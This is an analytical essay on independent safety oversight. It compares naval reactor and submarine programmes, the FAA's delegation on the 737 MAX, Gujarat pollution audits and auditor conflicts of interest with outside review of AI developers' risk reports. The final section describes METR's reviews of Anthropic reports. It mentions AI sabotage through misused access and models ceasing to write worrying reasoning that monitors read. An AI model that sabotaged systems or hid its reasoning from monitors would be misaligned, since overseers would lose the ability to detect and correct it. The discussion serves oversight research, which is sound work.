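NASA wanted a second company that could fly astronauts so it would not have to rely on SpaceX. That goal is sensible, and there is even a long-run safety argument for it, so a conscientious engineer can easily give it too much weight. If Isaacman is right, the technical authorities created after Columbia did not keep this goal from affecting NASA's judgment.

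Isaacman was criticising decisions made under earlier leaders, and had paid for two private missions with SpaceX. But the team had finished its report in November 2025, before he took office. Boeing designed and owned Starliner, unlike the shuttle, so NASA's engineers depended more on what the company told them. Reviewers had already found organisational problems after an uncrewed test went wrong in 2019, and Boeing had promised to change the authority of its engineering board, according to NASA.

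### Which parts could an AI developer copy?

Naval Reactors had advantages unrelated to its organisational structure. The government funded it, it had no commercial rival, and its technology changed slowly. Its forceful founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran it for 34 years. Comparing it with the Shuttle programme and SUBSAFE helps to separate the effects of these advantages from those of its structure.

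| | Naval Reactors | Shuttle programme | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government money, no commercial rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founder in charge for decades | Yes | No | No |
| How quickly a fault can become a disaster | Usually slowly | Quickly | Quickly |
| Experience by 2003 | More than 5,400 reactor-years | 113 flights | 40 years |
| Who settled technical disputes | Technical heads, then the director | Programme manager | Programme manager and technical authority had to agree |
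| Record by 2003 | No reported reactor accident | Two crews lost | No certified submarine lost |

Naval Reactors and the shuttle programme both had public money and no rival, so these conditions cannot explain the difference between them. The conditions also did not free NASA from pressure, since the Shuttle programme's budget and workforce fell by 40 percent in the 1990s. NASA's failures show only that the conditions are not enough, so they may still be necessary. None of the three programmes shows that a technical authority can stay sceptical inside a company that loses customers whenever it delays.

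SUBSAFE is the best evidence that the structure itself helps. It had no founder like Rickover, and a flooding submarine gives its crew little time to respond, yet SUBSAFE's record is also excellent. Naval Reactors has kept its record since Rickover left in 1982, so a dominant founder may matter more for setting up such a body than for maintaining it. Relying on one person also has risks. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, a submarine builder.

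An AI developer could copy many of the rules. It could give its head of safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an eight-year term that only two separate bodies could jointly end early. That person's staff could work inside the training teams, have the power to halt a run, and receive no bonuses tied to a launch. The developer could also send written dissents to whoever makes the final decision, and require those who want to release a model to show that it is safe.

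The Navy's accumulated experience is much harder to copy. Naval Reactors built 27 reactor designs in its first 55 years and changed them only when it saw a clear benefit. Its engineers expect to answer for their decisions throughout their careers, and its specifications contain the lessons of thousands of reactor-years. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, so its technical authority would often have to judge a new model before anyone had learned how the previous one fails.

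## What happens when a manufacturer's own staff certify its product?

NASA's technical authorities work for the organisation whose projects they check. In delegated certification, a manufacturer's employees also check their own employer's product, but on behalf of a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new American airliner, relies heavily on engineers who work for the company seeking approval. These engineers know the aircraft well and can see the evidence, but the manufacturer pays them.

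The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how certification by the manufacturer's own staff worked for an airliner model that had two crashes within five months, killing 346 people. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

### From the FAA's appointees to Boeing's

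Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

In 2005 the FAA created a programme that authorised whole companies, and finished introducing it in 2009. Boeing could then appoint and manage its own "authorised representatives", and had about 1,500 of them. Boeing's managers and advisers handled much of the communication with the FAA, partly because its specialists had been receiving too many questions.

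Boeing paid its engineers under both systems, so the main changes were who appointed them and who heard their concerns. One engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that under the old system they expected to lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, only 24 of them engineers, or one engineer for every 62 Boeing representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety.

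### How Boeing rated the danger of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS took its readings from one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force down a plane that was flying normally.

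Boeing had to rate how serious this failure would be. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. Boeing chose "major" for normal flight because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

Airlines had about 387 MAX jets by March 2019. If each flew eight hours a day, the fleet would fly 1.13 million hours a year. At the highest rate allowed for a "major" failure, the failure would happen about 11 times a year, and the pilots would have to respond correctly every time.

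A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. Two sensors that each gave a false reading once in 100,000 hours would both do so in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, if their failures were independent. Indonesian investigators found that the "major" rating also let Boeing skip a more rigorous analysis of how the failure could arise.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too optimistic. One of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". That was a good reason to test more crews, though one slow response does not show what a typical crew would do. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulations for the hazard rating moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the other warnings that a faulty sensor triggers. This made the test pilots' task easier than a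 real crew's.

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds too. The redesign raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing kept the system's "major" rating after the redesign.

The FAA certified the MAX a year later. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

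The day before the Lion Air plane crashed, another crew had survived the same fault on it. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser. Pilots could therefore recover, as Boeing had assumed, but this crew needed a third person to diagnose the problem.

### What the FAA did not hear

Boeing's representatives knew about several of these problems. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that more than one knew about the 10-second test and that none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. In 2016 another representative questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded there was "No real requirement violation". The FAA never heard about the concern.

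In 2013 Boeing staff also agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative approved this. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the meeting record shows that they kept it for internal use.

When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it did not notify the FAA office that had delegated the work. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know that the software had become more powerful when they let Boeing remove it from the crew manual. FAA test pilots did know, because the redesign affected flights they took part in, but they failed to pass the information on, so the agency is partly to blame.

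Some of this may have been deliberate deception. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. The representatives' silence looks more like motivated reasoning. They raised sensible questions, then accepted their colleagues' assurances that the design broke no rule.

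The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is a more serious criticism of delegation than a finding of rule-breaking would be, because enforcing the same process more strictly might not have helped.

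### How much pressure did the representatives feel?

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, while certification of the MAX was under way. Of the respondents, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond, and "potential" pressure could include mild episodes. Still, an independent check is unreliable if even roughly a third of the checkers feel this way. Two senior MAX managers told the House committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

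Some of the FAA's own staff had similar worries. The agency invited all 7,147 of its safety staff to take a survey in 2019 and 2020, and 1,814 did. Forty-three percent of respondents said the FAA did not delegate certification appropriately. That is about 780 people, who would make up 11 percent of the safety staff even if everyone who did not respond was satisfied. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

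Boeing could also influence tests that the FAA ran itself. After the crashes, the agency used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" these tests. According to a whistleblower, company officials reminded the pilots which switch to use.

### The 2020 reforms and the 2024 panel

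In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers still select the engineers, now called unit members, but the FAA must approve each new one.
- A manufacturer cannot forbid them to talk to the FAA, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on them.
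- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

The third rule would have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. The fourth covers software like MCAS, whatever the manufacturer calls it. But the manufacturer still pays the engineers who certify its aircraft.

The act also required an expert panel to review Boeing. The panel interviewed more than 250 people, and its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024). The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had separated its unit members from the design teams in 2021, which reduced opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used for furloughs,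 and some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice.

The panel's evidence came mostly from interviews and existing surveys, so it cannot show how often retaliation happened. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them less critical.

Interviewees at the FAA described cases in which its managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members. The engineers on both sides had done their jobs but were not consulted. In September 2024 the agency accepted all 53 recommendations in the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

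### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

Boeing set up an internal reporting system called Speak Up in 2019. The FAA's panel found that employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to report concerns to their managers. Managers could end up investigating complaints from within their own chain of command.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over handling the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

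Reporting can also protect a pilot from penalties. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, as long as the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days, the breach was inadvertent, and the pilot had not been found in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and the FAA can still record the violation.

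NASA has received more than two million reports under this system. Denmark offers better evidence that immunity encourages people to report. After it introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to 980. The same law also made reporting compulsory, which may explain some of the increase.

Nobody has isolated the effect of NASA's system on accidents. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a hazard is, because people have the most reason to report mistakes they might be punished for.

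NASA's reporting system collected warnings about the MAX. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a captain reported that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". But NASA cannot ground an aircraft, and the MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

Immunity from FAA penalties would do little for Boeing's engineers, because they mainly have reason to fear their employer. AI company staff who consider reporting a danger are in the same position. Reporting to an outside body that keeps their identity secret might help more, but if only five people know about a design problem, the employer may still be able to work out who reported it.

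### Boeing gets some of its authority back

The FAA delegates two kinds of approval. One covers an aircraft's design, including systems such as MCAS. The other, the airworthiness certificate, confirms that an individual finished plane is safe to fly. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

In January 2024, while the FAA was issuing the certificates for MAX jets, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. An independent check at the last step was not enough, because an inspector looking at a finished plane could not see bolts hidden behind the cabin wall. The agency responded by limiting production to 38 MAX jets a month and later sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged violations, according to AM 590 The Answer's *FAA restores Boeing's ability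 to certify Max jets for flight*.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the agency let Boeing certify all its new MAX and 787 jets again. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two sides had been issuing similar findings. By then, the production limit had risen to 47 planes a month.

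The alternating weeks were a useful test because Boeing's staff and the FAA's were judging similar planes from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups and that the company's authority depended on the result. They may become more lenient now that the comparison has ended. The test is also weak evidence about design approval, where engineers have to judge unfamiliar dangers.

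The FAA has kept more of the certification work for itself. In its August 2026 statement approving the smaller MAX-7, the agency said it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). The review took almost a decade.

### Does the MAX record support delegation?

Supporters of delegation argue that regulators have too few staff to check everything and know less about a design than its makers do. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, so the FAA would have to be much larger to do all of that work itself. The agency could also point out that only one passenger died on US airlines from 2010 to 2018.

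That record is weak evidence for the system introduced in 2009, because airlines were still flying many planes designed under the old one. The FAA certified two newer Boeing models, the 787 and the MAX, under the new system and grounded both for safety problems. It grounded the 787 because of battery fires, but the FAA itself had set special conditions for those batteries, so delegation was not the only cause.

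The argument about knowledge is stronger. Boeing's representatives spotted the danger of repeated activations, and one also asked what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS. A small team of government engineers might have missed both. But this only justifies using insiders to find problems, not letting their employer decide which ones the regulator hears about.

The FAA might not have made good use of the information either. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

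The FAA had to delegate most of the 91 tasks because it was short of staff, but it could still have kept responsibility for MCAS. It had originally retained responsibility for the software's safety documents and later delegated it to Boeing. To decide which tasks to keep, the agency needed to know which systems were new and dangerous, and it had relied on Boeing for that information.

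## Does it matter who chooses and pays the outside reviewer?

The engineers who certified the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf depended on Boeing for their careers. An outside firm's staff do not depend on the company under review in that way, but that company usually chooses the firm and pays its fees, so the firm may lose next year's work if it gives an unwelcome answer.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A two-year experiment there, run with the state's pollution regulator, changed who chose and paid the auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers could check an auditor's reading by sending someone else to measure the same chimney or waste pipe, usually within a couple of weeks.

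### How the ordinary audits worked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times, sample the waste water and boiler fumes, and report to the plant and the regulator. A report of illegal pollution could lead to a fine or closure.

The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors had to requalify every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

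Audit prices suggest that these safeguards failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. An auditor who took every sample would have lost money, so many probably skipped some.

The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollution, 19 percent of readings fell in that range. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent were.

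In the hypothetical AI release, the model scored 48 percent against a threshold of 50 percent. One result just under a limit doesn't prove that anyone skewed it, but a large cluster of such results is hard to explain innocently. In the case of the plants, the engineers' readings ruled out the main innocent explanation, that the plants were controlling their pollution just well enough to comply.

### What happened when the plants lost control

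The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
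4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5 percent. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported too many suspended-particle readings just within the limit.

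Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

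Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is because accurate reports changed plants' behaviour only where the plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases over ten times the limit.

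### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment cannot answer this, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. The researchers did not have enough plants to test each part separately, and they also expected the parts to depend on one another:

- If plants still chose their auditors, a random check would have to compete with the value of a reputation for leniency.
- If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.
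- If the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to invent the readings.

There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, because reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the researchers introduced it for all the plants in the new system at once, so something else that changed that season could have contributed to the rise.

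The checks probably deterred cheating more than their 20 percent rate suggests. If each visit had an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A regulator can therefore deter repeated cheating without redoing most of the work.

This only works when a second measurement can show that the first was wrong. Engineers can measure a chimney again, but no measurement can check an estimate that a new AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A regulator could repeat the tests behind that estimate, but would still have to judge what the results meant.

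### Can a reviewer serve a client and stay objective?

An auditor who makes up a reading knows it is false, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call this "moral seduction".

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

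The gap is modest, but the clients were imaginary and nobody had to justify an answer. The auditors were also probably wary of appearing biased, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment tested whether people could set aside a client's interests when they had a reason to. It put 112 volunteers in groups of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients on the value of a company, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's.

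The experts had valued the company at $14 million. On average, sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them, but on average they thought it had moved their valuations by less than $1 million.

The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. The private bias did not differ significantly between these groups. Each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of pay. But even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, were still biased towards the client's view in their private judgments.

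This suggests that paying reviewers from a central pool is not enough if they still think of the company as their client. In Gujarat, auditors could also tell from the new system that they were working for the regulator. Keeping reviewers at a distance from the company may also help. In a third experiment, agents who never met their clients were biased by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for those who sat beside them, though that difference could be due to chance.

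### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on ratings, but the company or bank issuing the debt usually pays for them and can switch to another agency.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this biases ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap was larger when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern is more informative than the gap alone, which could arise because the agencies use different methods or information. But companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also differ in other ways that affect their ratings.

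Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single rating agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had people who could judge the risk better, but the team closer to the customers issued the ratings.

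In 2008, New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that issuers would have to pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it likes, but the issuer can still choose a more generous agency next time.

Stock analysts had a similar conflict, because their banks wanted business from the companies the analysts covered. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, notes that 11 of the 16 analysts following the energy company Enron recommended buying its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

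### Why announcing the conflict can backfire

The most common remedy is to keep the arrangement and disclose the conflict of interest. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. Disclosure costs little, and it seems reasonable to expect people who know about a conflict to trust the advice less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. Their article has the same title as the dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some of the 147 students examined each jar closely and advised others, who saw it only briefly and had to estimate its value. The estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate, and so did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note beside the advice disclosed it.

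| | Advisers paid for accuracy | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 higher, but the estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, so their estimates became less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, and felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

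The coin jars were an imperfect test because even advisers with no conflict tended to guess too low, so some inflated advice was accidentally closer to the truth. Cain therefore ran a similar experiment with 261 people, using the prices of real houses, which participants judged more accurately. Average advice was about $204,000 when advisers had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a secret one and $255,000 when they disclosed it. A later replication with house prices also found that disclosure made advice more biased.

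Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of them make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Someone reading a real audit has the much harder task of guessing how much a sincere expert's judgment has shifted. Disclosure may still be worthwhile if it leads people to find another reviewer, but readers of a compulsory audit usually don't have another reviewer to turn to.

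### Auditor independence after Enron

Enron overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose this. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts could lose the firm both kinds of income.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Together with the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, it limits auditors' conflicts in four main ways:

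- **Shares.** An audit firm and the people working on an audit cannot own shares in the client, a ban that predates Enron.
- **Consulting.** The firm cannot sell an audit client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems.
- **Partner rotation.** The partner leading the audit must hand over to another after five years.
- **Hiring.** A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, appoints the auditor and sets its pay.

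The act also created an oversight board that can investigate and fine auditors. The board is the closest American equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

| | Ordinary Gujarat audit | Experimental Gujarat audit | US audit of a listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company's audit committee |
| Whose money pays | The plant's | A central pool's | The company's |
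| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineers, for 20 percent of readings | The oversight board, for a selection of audits |
| Limit on repeat work | Three years for the firm | New random assignment each year | Five years for the lead partner, none for the firm |

The American rules remove some of the auditor's stakes and give managers less control over hiring. But the company still pays the auditor, and its directors can still replace one they find too strict. In a 2002 article that Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that the act would not solve the problem, because slight ambiguity is enough to bias a judgment.

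Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to go further and make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. A new firm has less reason to defend its predecessor's work, and an auditor who knows that another firm will soon review the same books may be more careful. When only the partner changes, the new partner still belongs to a firm that wants to keep the client.

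The Gujarat evidence suggests that rotation does little by itself. Plants there already had to change audit firms after three years, yet 29 percent of readings were still falsely reassuring. The plants also chose the next firm, so firms still benefited from a reputation for leniency. The valuation experiments also suggest that rotation does little, because the agents became biased within a single session, long before a five-year limit would take effect.

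Rotation also means losing some of the knowledge that the previous reviewer built up. A new financial auditor has to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex settings last longer than a year. Someone reviewing an AI developer's tests would face the same trade-off.

### Does reputation keep reviewers honest?

Defenders of letting companies choose and pay their own reviewers argue that a reviewer's main asset is its reputation for accuracy. Nobody would pay for a review if everyone knew its conclusions could be bought, so a reviewer that wants to stay in business should protect that reputation.

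Evidence from Gujarat gives some support for this. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms working under the ordinary system. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, although the shortfall was statistically significant for only seven. The other two were about right, and they had stayed in business even though most plants wanted low readings.

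More accurate firms also seemed to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Clients of the more accurate firms were about 5 percentage points less likely to face costly penalties, such as closure orders, against an average of 23 percent. The researchers think the regulator knew which auditors were honest, so a clean plant could show it was clean by hiring one.

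Dirty plants had no reason to do the same, so they hired lenient firms. Reputation therefore produced honest reviews mainly for the plants that least needed them. A regulator could treat the choice of a lenient firm as a warning sign, but it would first have to know which firms were lenient.

A reviewer's incentives also depend on whose approval they need. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with conflicts of interest in another coin-jar experiment and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Those clients used the advice themselves and wanted it to be accurate. A company hiring an auditor may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one, in which case auditors can win business by being lenient.

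Reputation works best as a safeguard when the people who rely on a review choose the reviewer and soon find out whether the review was right. Arthur Andersen had a valuable name to protect, but investors learned how bad its audits of Enron were only when Enron was collapsing.

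## What have outside reviewers of AI risk reports found?

Anthropic has let outsiders review its risk assessments since 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote most of the published reviews. It has usually agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but has found serious faults in how the company assessed it. METR's review of one section of the February 2026 risk report is the most informative, because METR could trace the evidence back to the questionnaire that produced it.

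### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The fear is that AI able to do research by itself could make weapons, or AI itself, advance faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from being able to do this because it could not yet replace an entry-level researcher.

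Anthropic's tests no longer clearly ruled out that the model could match an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold the test's designer had set for ruling out a match. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who reported that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task. Surveying them was reasonable because people who work with a model every day notice failures that tests miss, but opinions leave more room for motivated reasoning than scores do.

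On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified flaws at almost every stage, and rated each by how much doubt it cast on the argument:

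| Stage | Flaw | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | It covered full replacement of researchers, but AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its direction | Significant |
| Wording | The key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" | Minor |
| Offering answers | The lowest option was "<50% chance" | Significant |
| Following up | Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
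| Reporting | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |

The survey's main limitation was its answer options. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance of replacing junior researchers within three months at 2 percent or at 45 percent, and a 45 percent chance would not support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in any number.

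Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of them had probably misread the question, but the other 11 could have misread it too, and nobody checked. In the hypothetical release, a team that would rerun crashed tests after 13 successes but not after 12 is checking just as selectively. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

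One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it still leaves 15 people below 50 percent and one unknown. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. The risk report's summary left them out, much as the head of safety left out the crashed tests when shortening the memo.

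METR also wanted more respondents, though it rated the small sample as a minor issue. That seems right, because a larger sample would not remove a bias that most of the staff share. It was more worried about whether people can judge how much AI helps them, based on its own experiments with programmers. In the best known of these, in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Misjudgments of that kind would make a model look too capable, so some of the survey's errors may have overstated the risk.

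### Agreement on the risk, but not on the evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, as did the months people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, and its staff may have known more than they put in writing. But evidence from months of public use exists only after a release. METR began its review on March 6, when Opus 4.6 was already public, and sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25. The review could improve the next risk report, but it came too late to inform the release decision.

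METR finished two versions of the review in late April. The second took account of two corrections that it expected Anthropic to make: stating that one respondent had never directly answered, and describing the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the questionnaire had. Both corrections concern how the survey was reported. The survey's wording and answer options could not be fixed after it was over, so METR could only recommend changes for the next one. METR (2026) advises readers to use the first version, which covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. This practice is useful because readers could not see what the reviewer had caught if the review covered only the corrected report.

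By August, Anthropic had added a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can diagnose real problems that the company's researchers have solved. Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8 percent, and the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Unlike the survey, the test gives outsiders a number to dispute.

### What did the sabotage reviews change?

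The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), contains the best example of an outsider making a risk report less optimistic. The report covered sabotage, in which an AI model misuses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. METR received the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which the report's argument depended.

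One item concerned the reasoning that models write out before answering, which researchers read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises worrying thoughts, a model may stop writing them down, and their absence is then weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

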